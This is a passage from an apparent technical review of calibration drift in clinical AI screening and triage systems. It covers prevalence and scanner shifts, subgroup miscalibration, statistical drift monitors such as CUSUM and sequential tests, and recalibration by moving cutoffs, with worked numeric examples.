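Suppose a disease becomes more common, but sick patients look the way sick patients always did, and healthy patients look the way healthy ones did. The system gives each image the same score as before. The score now means something different, because a given image is more likely to come from a sick patient. If prevalence goes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a calibrated score $s$ corresponds to a new risk $s'$:

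$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

When prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, the odds of disease rise by a factor of 2.25, from 1:9 to 1:4. A score of 2% corresponds to odds of 0.0204. Multiplying those odds by 2.25 gives 0.0459, so a patient with that score now has a risk of about 4.4%. A hospital would have to lower its cutoff to a score of 0.9% to clear only patients whose risk is below 2%.

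If prevalence doubles from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes, the number of missed patients doubles too, but the miss rate stays the same because it depends only on how the system scores sick patients. Suppose a system clears 2% of sick patients and 60% of the others. Among 10,000 patients at the old prevalence, it clears 5,420, of whom 20 are sick. At the new prevalence, it clears 4,840, of whom 40 are sick. A cutoff chosen to limit the miss rate therefore still works when only prevalence changes. A cutoff chosen by weighing the burden of a review against the harm of a miss no longer works, because it assumes that the score equals the patient's actual risk, which changes with prevalence.

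Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, deliberately created a large prevalence gap. Their model predicts which children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, have medium or giant coronary artery aneurysms. Only 2.4% of the training patients had them, so the researchers resampled the training data to raise this to 49%, a common way to help a model learn from rare cases. By the odds formula, a score of 50% from such a model means an actual risk of about 2.5%. When they tested it on a group of children with the natural prevalence, the predicted risks were about 18 times too high overall. The calibration slope was still 0.94, close to the ideal of 1, and so did not reveal the error, though the test group included only 16 children with such aneurysms.

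Outside such experiments, prevalence rarely changes alone. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of the tumours were malignant, compared with 10% at the other centres. If only prevalence differed, a predicted risk of 2% that was correct at the other centres would correspond to an actual risk of about 6% at the specialist ones. But patients' average age also ranged from 43 to 56 among the nine largest centres, and all the models were better at ranking patients by risk at the specialist centres.

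### Changed patient mix

If a hospital's patients are older than those in the test, and the model estimates risk correctly at every age, its scores remain calibrated. More patients get high scores, so the system clears fewer. The model can still get worse at ranking patients by risk if the new patients are very alike, because their scores are close together. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 heart-disease models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike.

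A model is usually less reliable for kinds of patients who were rare in its training data. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model developed at one Chinese hospital and tested at another. It predicts whether a thyroid cancer will stop responding to radioactive iodine, which happened to about 15% of patients at each hospital. One of its main predictors is a mutation found in 7.5% of the training patients and 23.8% of patients at the second hospital.

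The AUROC was nearly the same at both hospitals, 0.896 in patients held back for testing at the first and 0.892 at the second. But the model underestimated risk at the first hospital, where the average prediction was 7.3% and the observed rate was 15.6%, and overestimated it at the second, where the average prediction was 24.1% and the observed rate was 14.8%. With the same cutoff of 24.5%, it flagged 11 of 90 patients at the first hospital, 2 of them wrongly, and 35 of 122 at the second, 21 of them wrongly.

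The calibration slope at the second hospital was only 0.304, which means that the predicted differences between patients, in log odds, were about three times too large. The scores were already too extreme at the first hospital, where the slope was 0.366, so the move did not cause the problem. With 14 and 18 patients whose cancers stopped responding, neither slope is precise.

### Changed measurement

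A new scanner can change patients' scores even when the patients themselves have not changed. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran ProFound AI, which scores mammograms from 0 to 100, on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. The researchers chose the single cutoff that worked best across all three makes combined, 23, and counted how many examinations reached it.

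| Machine | Median score | Examinations flagged | Screen-detected cancers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 2 of 62 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 12 of 33 |

The machines were at different sites, so the women could also have differed. But after adjusting for age, breast density, family history and other factors, Blum and colleagues still found that Philips images scored about 10 points lower on average. An executive at the software's maker said most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Even with a separate cutoff for each machine, the software would have missed eight of the 33 Philips cancers. The researchers suggest that screening programmes may have to stop using AI on some devices. The numbers of cancers are small, but the gap between 12 missed out of 33 and four out of 82 is unlikely to be due to chance.

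New software on the same machine can have a similar effect. When researchers ran a commercial AI system on past mammograms from north-east Scotland, the share of women it would have recalled for further tests jumped on four machines at different dates. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software. The monthly recall rate was 8% to 13% before the upgrades and 24% to 39% afterwards. The AI system stayed the same, and the first human reader's recall rate hardly changed.

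Clinic staff would soon notice a jump like this in live use because they would have to handle the extra recalls. The Philips scores were too low instead. A clinic whose new machine lowered every score would see its workload fall, as it expected when it bought the software, and would have no immediate reason to suspect that the software was missing more cancers.

In practice, several changes often happen together. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system silently at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, using cutoffs set on data from around 2016. They wanted the system's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first human reader's. After about two weeks, the system's recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other,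 compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human readers. The system's AUROC was 0.98, the same as in the older data.

Kelly and colleagues think newer machines were one cause. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. They also point to a different mix of cases and to human readers, who had become more selective since 2016, but the study can't separate the effects of the three.

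Measurement also includes how people record data. Van Calster and colleagues describe 40 clinicians who recorded whether women with ovarian tumours used hormonal therapy. The share recorded as users ranged from roughly 0% to 20% across clinicians, partly because they disagreed about what counted. More careful recording can make a model perform worse if it was fitted to careless records.

### A changed link between inputs and outcome

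Patients with the same measurements can have a different risk than before. EuroSCORE, a model from the 1990s, predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Surgeons were operating on patients whom the model rated as riskier, but fewer of them died because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

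The same paper reports a study by Davis and colleagues of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. They built models of several types, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, on patients admitted in 2003, and applied them to admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model, including the more flexible machine-learning ones, increasingly overestimated the risk. The incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. By the odds formula, that fall alone would reduce the actual risk for patients with a previously well-calibrated prediction of 20% to about 16.5%. Patients also became older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, so the study does not isolate one cause.

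With overestimates like these, too few patients fall below the low-risk cutoff, and staff do unnecessary reviews. Underestimates are more dangerous because the system clears patients whose true risk is above the cutoff.

A model can also rely on cues unrelated to the disease. One deep-learning model for hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.78 on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data. When researchers compared fracture patients with similar patients who had no fracture, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner, the priority of the order and other details of hospital routine, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Van Calster and colleagues note that this suggests factors such as scanner type had inflated the predictions. In a hospital that sends suspected fractures to a different scanner, the same cue could produce wrong predictions, and both ranking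 and calibration would then fail.

### An updated model

A developer can cause a similar problem by improving the product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the Transpara software on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations, so any difference came from the software. A clinic that cleared scores of 1 to 7 would have cleared 80,136 examinations with the old version and 80,483 with the new one, a difference of less than half a percent.

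The examinations cleared with the old version included 32 screen-detected cancers and 61 interval cancers, while those cleared with the new version included 10 and 67. The Norwegian study also found that 23 of the 200 interval cancers moved up into the top score and 24 moved out of it, so the total fell by only one even though almost a quarter of the cases had moved. A clinic that tracked only the number of cleared examinations could easily conclude that the update had made no difference.

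### Treatment prompted by the system

Treating patients because of their risk scores can make accurate scores look too high. Suppose 1,000 hospital patients score 30% for a dangerous complication, and the ward gives early treatment to everyone who scores above 20%. Without early treatment, 300 would have the complication. If treatment prevents half of these cases, the records show a rate of 15%. The model then seems to overestimate risk by a factor of two, although its scores were accurate for untreated patients. If the developer adjusts the model to fit these records, the next such patient scores 15%, falls below the cutoff and gets no early treatment.

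Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult topic because nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. Sepsis alerts, such as those from the Epic sepsis model used in American hospitals, have this problem whenever they lead a doctor to give antibiotics sooner. Patients the system clears are less affected because it prompts no treatment for them, but hospitals are least likely to check their outcomes.

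### When the average hides two opposite errors

All these changes can affect one group of patients more than another, and an overall check may then find nothing wrong. Suppose 2,000 patients all score 4% and 80 turn out to be positive, so the score is perfectly calibrated overall. But if the patients come from two groups of 1,000, with 10 positives in one and 70 in the other, the true risks are 1% and 7%. A hospital that reviews everyone with a risk above 5% would clear all 2,000, including the second group, which it meant to review. Obermeyer and colleagues found an error of this kind in a health-risk score widely used in the United States, where Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

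Kelly and colleagues checked their mammography system for such differences and found that its calibration was broadly similar across groups near the cutoffs they used. The system did somewhat overestimate risk for Asian women and women in their fifties, mostly at higher scores.

Letting a system pass its uncertain cases to people can hurt the groups it already handles badly. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) let models abstain when their confidence was low, on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose, but the gaps between groups often widened, and accuracy fell for some groups.

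This happens when a model is confidently wrong about a group. In one of the tests, the model had to tell waterbirds from land birds, and most of the waterbirds in its training photographs appeared in front of water. Such a model can be very sure that a duck in a forest is a land bird. In an invented example, a model classifies 95% of 900 common cases correctly, but only 40 of 100 unusual ones. After it abstains on the cases it is least sure of, it still classifies 750 common cases, 743 of them correctly, and 65 unusual ones, 20 of them correctly. Overall accuracy has risen from 89.5% to 93.6%, but accuracy on the unusual cases has fallen from 40% to 31%, because the model was less sure of its correct answers on those cases than of its mistakes. No confidence cutoff can send a case to a reviewer if the model is sure of a wrong answer, and a stricter cutoff may remove more correct answers than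 mistakes from the cases decided automatically.

### Equal calibration and equal error rates

It would be natural to ask for a score that is calibrated within every group and also produces the same errors in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this is generally impossible when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of positive cases. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $x$ the average score of its positive cases and $y$ the average score of its negative ones. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

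$$p = px + (1-p)y, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{y}{1-x}$$

If two groups have the same $x$ and the same $y$, the right-hand side is the same for both, so they must also have the same $p$. The only exception is a perfect model, which scores every positive case 1 and every negative case 0.

The result concerns average scores, but a similar conflict appears in the error rates at a cutoff. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each, everyone scores either 1% or 30%, and each score exactly matches the true rate in both groups. The cutoff is 2%, so the system clears everyone who scores 1%.

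| | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring 1% | 900 | 600 |
| People scoring 30% | 100 | 400 |
| Positive cases | 39 | 126 |
| Positive cases cleared | 9 (23%) | 6 (5%) |
| Negative cases sent to review | 70 of 961 (7%) | 280 of 874 (32%) |

The single cutoff treats people with the same risk alike, but a sick person in the lower-risk group is almost five times as likely to be missed, and a healthy person in the higher-risk group is more than four times as likely to face an unnecessary review. The hospital could even out the miss rates by using a stricter cutoff for the lower-risk group, but it would then review some people and clear others with the same risk. Someone has to decide whether equal miss rates or equal treatment of people with the same risk matters more for the task. A difference in miss rates between two groups is worth explaining, but it doesn't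 prove that the scores are miscalibrated.

Checking calibration one characteristic at a time is not enough either. Suppose the 2,000 patients in the earlier example, who all score 4%, are divided equally into older women, older men, younger women and younger men. If the true risk is 7% for older women and younger men and 1% for the other two groups, it averages 4% among women, men, older patients and younger patients. The score would pass a check by sex and a check by age, although it is wrong for every patient.

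Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter standard in *Multicalibration*. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every group of a large collection chosen in advance, where the groups may overlap. For each group $g$ and each score $s$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\ \text{case in } g)\approx s$$

The score of 4% in the example would fail if the collection included older women. The standard protects only the groups that somebody thought to include and for which there is enough data. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a screening programme needs 150 to 200 cancers in a group to measure the software's sensitivity for that group to within five percentage points. Their study of 115,973 women included only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity, before any further division by age or machine.

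## How calibration drift is detected in live use

To detect calibration drift, a hospital has to compare recent scores with recent outcomes, but most cleared cases never get a label.

### Random review of cleared cases

If a hospital calculates the miss rate from reviewed cases alone, it always gets zero, because it knows only about the positive cases that the system flagged. Some missed patients come back with symptoms, but often late, and a slow-growing tumour may cause none for years. Calibration checks have the same problem, which statisticians call verification bias. With a cutoff of 2%, the hospital finds out how many of the patients who scored 5% or 30% were ill, but not how many of those who scored 1% were.

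Reviewing a random sample of cleared cases can put an upper limit on how many positives a system misses. Suppose a hospital's system clears 100,000 cases in a year, and reviewers check 1,000 of them at random and find no positives. By the same calculation as in a test before release, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of cleared cases are positive ($0.997^{1000}$ is about 5%), which still allows for about 300 missed cases. If reviewers overlook a quarter of the positives they see, the limit rises to about 0.4%, or 400 cases.

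How bad 300 misses would be depends on how many positive cases the system caught. If it caught 1,000, then 300 misses among the cleared cases would mean a miss rate of 23%. To show that the miss rate was no higher than 1%, the hospital would have to rule out 11 or more misses among the 100,000 cleared cases, which would take a random sample of about 24,000 with no positives in it.

Small groups fare worse. If 50 of the 1,000 reviewed cases come from one ethnic group, a clean result shows only that the share of positives among that group's cleared cases is below about 5.8%. The hospital can review more cases from the group, or more cases near the cutoff, where it expects more mistakes. It then has to correct for the uneven sampling by dividing each positive case by its chance of selection. If $\pi_i$ is that chance for case $i$, and $N$ is the number of cleared cases, the estimated share of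 positives is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}}\frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

For example, suppose 10,000 cleared cases score just below the cutoff and 90,000 score far below it. Reviewers check 10% of the borderline cases and find eight positives, and they check 1% of the others and find one. The raw share is 9 out of 1,900, or 0.47%. Dividing each count by its sampling rate gives an estimated 8/0.10 + 1/0.01 = 180 positives, or 0.18% of the cleared cases. A single patient accounts for 100 of those 180, so the estimate would have been 80 if the reviewers had picked a patient without the condition instead.

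Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that weighted monitoring can become unreliable and raise more false alarms when some cases have a very small chance of being selected for review. If a case has no chance of selection, weighting can't help. For example, a hospital that reviews only borderline cases will never find the patients whom the system confidently and wrongly cleared.

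### Comparing scores and outcomes over time

Once a hospital has labels, it can divide the number of positives observed each month by the number expected, which is the sum of the scores. A ratio of 1 means the scores are right on average. Suppose 2,000 labelled cases a month have an average score of 5%, so the hospital expects 100 positives. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10. If the hospital sets limits that a well-calibrated model crosses in 5% of months, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With limits three standard deviations out, at 71 and 129, that chance falls to about 3%.

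The wider limits make detection slower. If the true rate of positives rises by a fifth, to 120 a month, the count has about a one in five chance of exceeding 129 each month, so the alarm comes after about five months on average. The ratio can also stay at 1 while scores are too low for some patients and too high for others.

A calibration curve or an ECE calculated on recent cases can reveal such errors. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a design for bedside alerts that calculates the ECE over a rolling window of cases with known outcomes. If the ECE stays too far above its original value, the software recalibrates the scores. Waiting for a sustained rise avoids reacting to one unlucky week, but it delays recalibration.

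A short window of recent cases responds quickly to change but may contain too few cases, while a long one mixes new cases with outdated ones. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients hospitalised with COVID-19, selected the latest 2,000 patients for updating its models.

*Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that adapts the window to the data. It keeps a calibration curve and adjusts it slightly after each new outcome. It tracks how far the scores are from the curve, using a window that grows while this error is stable. If the error is clearly larger in the newer part of the window than in the older part, the system raises an alarm. The system detected drift accurately in simulations and case studies. According to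 Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the team works, it also identifies which data to use for updating the model.

*Driftage* describes ADWIN, a well-known adaptive-window method that splits the window in two and compares the averages of the two parts. If the averages differ too much, ADWIN drops the older part. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how large a difference is allowed. A lower value produces fewer false alarms but may miss real drift.

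Drift takes longer to detect when new cases arrive slowly. Suppose the share of positives rises from 10% to 13% while the scores stay the same. With 1,000 cases from before the change and 200 from after it, the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 cases from after the change, the difference is about 2.1 standard errors. That still may not trigger an alarm, because a method that tries many ways of splitting the window needs a larger difference than a single comparison does.

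### Adding up small discrepancies

A small change may never push any one month over its limit, even if every month is slightly off in the same direction. Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) tests, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, add up these discrepancies. For each labelled case, the monitor subtracts the score from the outcome (1 or 0) and adds the result to a running sum. A patient with a score of 10% adds 0.9 to the sum if the complication occurs and subtracts 0.1 if it does not. If the scores are calibrated, the sum fluctuates around zero. If patients scored at 10% have a true risk of 15%, the sum rises by 20 on average over 400 patients, while chance alone would typically move it by about 6.

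Since nobody knows in advance when a change will begin, the monitor calculates the sum from every possible starting case $s$ up to the current case $t$ and uses the largest:

$$C(t)=\max_{s\le t}\left|\sum_{i=s}^{t}(Y_i-S_i)\right|$$

The method raises an alarm when $C(t)$ exceeds a limit, which Feng and colleagues set by simulation. They generate many sets of artificial outcomes for the actual patients, assuming nothing has changed, and calculate $C(t)$ for each set. They then choose the limit at each point so that only a small share of the simulations have crossed it at or before that point. A false-alarm rate of 10% therefore applies to the whole monitoring period, not to each check. In their tests, the method kept to the chosen rate only if it had enough cases from before monitoring began to establish how the model normally performed.

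The researchers also tried the method on past records from a San Francisco hospital. They trained a model on patients treated between January 2018 and May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, then monitored it from mid-December 2019. They accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. The sum began to climb in May 2020, but the alarm came only in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and some patients had been exposed to the virus. The alarm could not show which of these was responsible.

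### Searching for a miscalibrated group

A cumulative sum can also look for a group of patients whose scores are wrong, if the cases are in a different order. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, developed a test that works as follows when the concern is that scores are too low:

1. The auditor chooses a tolerance, such as 2.5 percentage points, and divides the labelled cases into two parts.
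2. On one part, the auditor trains several models to predict which patients have a true risk above their score plus the tolerance, and by how much.
3. The auditor sorts the other part by this predicted excess, largest first, and adds up the actual excess, giving more weight to cases with a larger predicted excess. If a badly scored group exists and the models have found it, the sum rises steeply and then levels off or falls.
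4. A computer repeats the calculation with artificial outcomes in which every patient's true risk equals the score plus the tolerance. If the real peak is higher than 95% of the artificial ones, the auditor concludes that such a group exists.

The simulation accounts for the number of models tried, so an acceptable model has at most a 5% chance of failing. The test examines one batch of cases at a time and does not monitor continuously, so a hospital that uses it once a year could take a year or more to notice a problem.

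Feng and colleagues applied the test to a model that predicted death within a year for patients at a San Francisco hospital. They repeatedly drew audit samples of 4,000 to 8,000 patients. When the samples were large enough, the test found underestimated risks every time, more than five times as often as the other methods did. Follow-up plots pointed to patients under 60 with predicted risks above 40%. Checking by age and by score separately might have missed this group. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) applies the same test to skin-cancer detection.

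The test is still limited to the patients in its sample and their recorded characteristics. It cannot detect a group of wrongly cleared patients if the sample contains only flagged patients.

### Checking after every case

Jenkins and colleagues suggest that hospitals could check a model after every new case or at set intervals. Economic forecasters have long used this approach, known as prequential testing, but as of 2021 researchers working on clinical prediction models had not yet adopted it. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable for repeated checks because each additional check increases the overall chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests can keep the overall false-alarm rate fixed regardless of how often the model is checked.

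One such test works like a running bet that too many cleared cases are positive. Suppose a hospital tolerates positives in 0.1% of cleared cases and wants to detect a rise to 0.5%. The hospital starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after reviewing each randomly chosen case. A positive case is five times as likely at 0.5% as at 0.1%, so finding one multiplies the stake by 5. A negative case is slightly less likely at 0.5%, so finding one multiplies the stake by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996.

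If the true share is 0.1% or lower, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The hospital can therefore raise an alarm at 20 and have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. Three positives in the first 300 reviews would be enough to raise the alarm. If the true share is 0.5%, the alarm comes after roughly 900 reviews on average, or about nine weeks at 100 reviews a week.

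Running many tests at once raises the chance of a false alarm, just as repeating one test does. If a hospital monitors 20 independent groups and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends methods that limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms and remain valid under continuous checking.

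### Late labels and treated patients

The CUSUM test in the nausea study assumes that outcomes arrive immediately. In cancer screening, a biopsy may confirm a tumour within weeks, but confirming that a woman was healthy can take two years without a diagnosis. If a monitor uses whatever outcomes have arrived, its recent cases will be mostly cancers, and the scores will look far too low. The hospital can avoid this by waiting equally long for every patient, but then it learns about a change up to two years late.

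Hospitals can also substitute an earlier outcome for a later one. Dolin and colleagues give the examples of laboratory results, billing codes and readmission within 30 days in place of a 90-day outcome. These substitutes contain errors, and their relation to the real outcome can change over time. A hospital that switches to a new billing system might see an apparent drop in disease and wrongly lower its risk estimates.

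Because treatment can prevent the predicted outcome, Feng and colleagues considered monitoring only untreated patients. But doctors tend to treat patients with high scores, and they do so more often as they come to trust the model. Suppose 800 patients have a 5% risk of a complication and 200 have a 30% risk. If doctors treat 100 of the 200 high-risk patients, 70 of the 900 untreated patients (7.8%) have the complication. If doctors treat 190 of the 200 a year later, 43 of the 810 untreated patients (5.3%) have it. The rate among untreated patients has fallen by almost a third, even though the disease and the model have not changed.

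Comparing outcomes with scores avoids this error, because the expected number of complications also falls from 70 to 43. But doctors also use information that the model doesn't have. If they treat the sickest-looking of the patients who score 30%, fewer than 30% of the others will have the complication, and the scores will seem too high. Feng and colleagues show that a monitor can still detect changes in calibration as long as this bias stays constant. In a simulation where the doctors' habits changed at the same moment as the patients' risk, the chance of detecting the change fell by 30%.

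Excessive trust in a model can also hide its decline. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and hardly anyone below it. When the risk changed mainly for the highest-risk patients, the alarm came much later, because few of them remained untreated. The paper mentions a possible remedy: withholding the model's recommendation for some randomly chosen patients where this is ethical.

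### Monitoring without labels

A hospital can look for changes while it waits for labels. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes monitors that compare the model's recent inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period. For example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of cases at or below each possible score in the two periods and finds the largest difference. The monitor raises an alarm if a difference that large would be unlikely by chance.

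Such a test could have caught the low scores on Philips mammography machines in the Swiss screening programme from a few hundred examinations. With very large samples, however, it also detects trivial changes. With 100,000 cases in each period, a difference of 0.6 percentage points triggers an alarm at the 5% level, even if it affects no patients.

An update can also change which cancers a system clears while the number of cleared cases stays almost the same, as with the two versions of Transpara in Norway. A hospital could detect such an update by running the same archived cases through the software every month and comparing the scores case by case. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 gave different answers to 25.5% of the questions on a radiology exam when researchers repeated them several months later. Some of these differences may be random, since a language model can answer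 the same question differently on the same day. Rerunning archived cases would not detect changes in the hospital's patients.

Some methods estimate performance without labels by assuming that the scores are calibrated, which is what the hospital wants to check. Under that assumption, the sum of the scores is the expected number of positives. Suppose a system clears 100,000 cases with an average score of 0.1% and flags 20,000 with an average score of 5%. The expected number of positives is then 100 among the cleared cases and 1,000 among the flagged ones, so the estimated miss rate is 100 out of 1,100, or 9%. This estimate adjusts correctly if more patients with low scores arrive. But if the true risk of the cleared patients triples while their scores stay the same, the actual miss rate rises to 23% and the estimate stays at 9%.

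Auditors can also estimate how common a disease has become from the share of patients a system flags. Suppose the system flagged 98% of sick patients and 40% of healthy patients in testing. If it now flags 51.6% of all patients, the prevalence must be 20%, since 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 40% = 51.6%. Dolin and colleagues point to Black Box Shift Estimation, a method based on this idea. It works only if sick and healthy patients look the way they did in testing. If a new scanner makes the system flag more healthy patients, the calculation will wrongly show a rise in disease.

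### Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model

A separate group of models can check each answer as it comes in. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for software that detects bleeding in CT scans of the head. Its Ensemble Monitoring Model consists of five neural networks trained for the same task on 18,370 labelled scans from a public collection. It runs each new scan through all five and counts how many agree with the software's answer. If too few agree, the radiologist should set the answer aside and read the scan in the usual way. The method needs only the software's final answer, so it works with commercial products that provide no other output.

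The researchers tested it on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 45% of which showed a bleed. They monitored an open-source model and a commercial product cleared by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. The results for the commercial product were as follows:

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

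The product was wrong about four times as often when at least one network disagreed with it, so disagreement was a useful warning. But all five networks agreed with 138 of its 592 wrong answers. Judging from the breakdown of the results and the number of bleeds in the test, 117 of these 138 scans contained a bleed that the product and all five networks missed. Most of the 138 involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding.

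Agreement among all six models would therefore be a risky reason to clear a scan. Of the 964 scans that all six called free of bleeding, 12% contained a bleed. In a clinic where 5% of patients have a bleed, the same error rates would lower this to just under 1%. Those patients would still be the hardest to find, because nothing in the output would distinguish them from patients without a bleed. Fang and colleagues warn that such agreement could give doctors false confidence.

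The benefit also depended on the product's answer. The researchers estimated the effect of having radiologists recheck the low-agreement cases and correct every error. At a prevalence of 5%, this improved accuracy by 38% in relative terms for scans where the product had reported a bleed, and only 0.14% of those scans were rechecked needlessly. For scans where it had reported no bleed, accuracy improved by 0.41% and 1.4% were rechecked needlessly. The no-bleed answers matter most for clearing cases, and for them the monitor was worthwhile only at 30% prevalence, the highest in the study.

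Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track the level of agreement among the six models over time and treat a shift as a sign of drift. They did not test this. If a new scanner made faint bleeds harder for all of them to detect, agreement could stay the same or rise while more patients went undiagnosed.

### What no label-free method can detect

None of these methods can reliably detect a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. Suppose a model gives 10,000 patients a 1% risk of illness this year, and 1% of them turn out to be ill. Next year the hospital sees 10,000 patients with identical records and scores, but a new strain of the disease makes 3% of them ill. Label-free methods use only the records and scores, so their results must be the same in both years.

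When the link between inputs and outcomes changes, something observable often changes too. The pandemic, for example, changed both which patients had surgery and how they fared, so a test of the inputs might have given an early warning. A hospital could respond to such an alarm by reviewing more cleared cases, but the miss rate can also change without triggering an alarm.

### Monitoring as formal hypothesis testing

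Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor AI tools using formal statistical tests with known error rates. They describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and few AI health tools registered with the FDA come with a monitoring plan. Patients may be harmed before doctors notice a decline in a tool's performance. A formal test requires the hospital to decide in advance how large a decline matters and how many false alarms it will accept, so a regulator can check and repeat the result.

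The paper proposes testing for changes in the data first, and then testing whether performance has suffered. If $M_0$ is the model's performance before release, $M_1$ its performance now and $\tau$ the largest acceptable decline, the hospital tests

$$H_0: M_0-M_1\le\tau \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: M_0-M_1>\tau$$

A hospital can test whether a model's current performance is below a fixed minimum, or whether its errors have become more common among certain kinds of patients. If the model has declined, the hospital identifies the affected groups, collects more labels from them and recalibrates the scores.

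The paper compares its proposal with three alternatives. Models that keep learning from new data need a steady supply of labels and are hard to audit because they constantly change. Bayesian change-point methods require reliable prior assumptions, which hospitals seldom have. Conformal methods rely on exchangeability, which real hospital data often violate. These objections are fair, but some also apply to the proposal, which assumes that cases within each period are independent and come from the same distribution, and which needs labels for its performance tests. The paper acknowledges that scarce labels, gradual declines and the search for affected groups are open problems, and that its framework does not cover language models.

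A hospital that pays for labels only after an input test raises an alarm will miss a change that affects outcomes but not inputs. Continuously reviewing a small random sample of cases avoids this problem because the reviews don't depend on an alarm.

A more basic problem is that the test above treats the model as good enough until the data show otherwise. Dolin and colleagues consider the test useful for showing that performance has held up, but it can also miss a decline because it has too few cases. A hospital that reviews 50 cleared cases from a group and finds no positives has no evidence of a problem, even though up to 5.8% of that group's cleared cases could be positive.

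For a safety check, the hospital could reverse the hypotheses. It would presume that too many cleared cases are positive, and continue clearing cases only after collecting enough evidence to reject this. With a limit of 0.3%, the review of 1,000 cases that found no positives would barely pass. The group with only 50 of those cases would not pass until reviewers had checked about 950 more of its cleared cases and found no positives.

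## How calibration and cutoffs are corrected

When monitoring shows that a system's scores no longer match outcomes, the smallest correction the hospital and the developer can make is to move the cutoff and leave the scores alone. Larger corrections adjust the scores with a formula or retrain the model. The hospital can also stop clearing cases automatically. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats standard advice to measure how the existing model performs on the new patients before changing it.

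### Moving the cutoff or shifting the scores

Take the earlier example of a model calibrated at a prevalence of 10% and used at 20%, where the odds of disease at every score are 2.25 times higher. Every patient's log-odds are too low by ln 2.25, or 0.81, and adding that number corrects the scores:

$$\text{logit}(S')=\text{logit}(S)+0.81$$

A hospital that wants to review everyone with a risk above 2% can shift the scores up, which statisticians call an intercept shift, and keep its 2% cutoff. Or it can keep the scores and lower the cutoff to 0.9%. Either way, the same patients go to review.

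The equivalence is general. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, point out that for every recalibration that preserves the order of the scores, some cutoff on the original score gives the same result. If the correction multiplies the log-odds by $b$ and adds $a$, a cutoff of $t$ on the corrected score matches a cutoff $c$ on the original one, where

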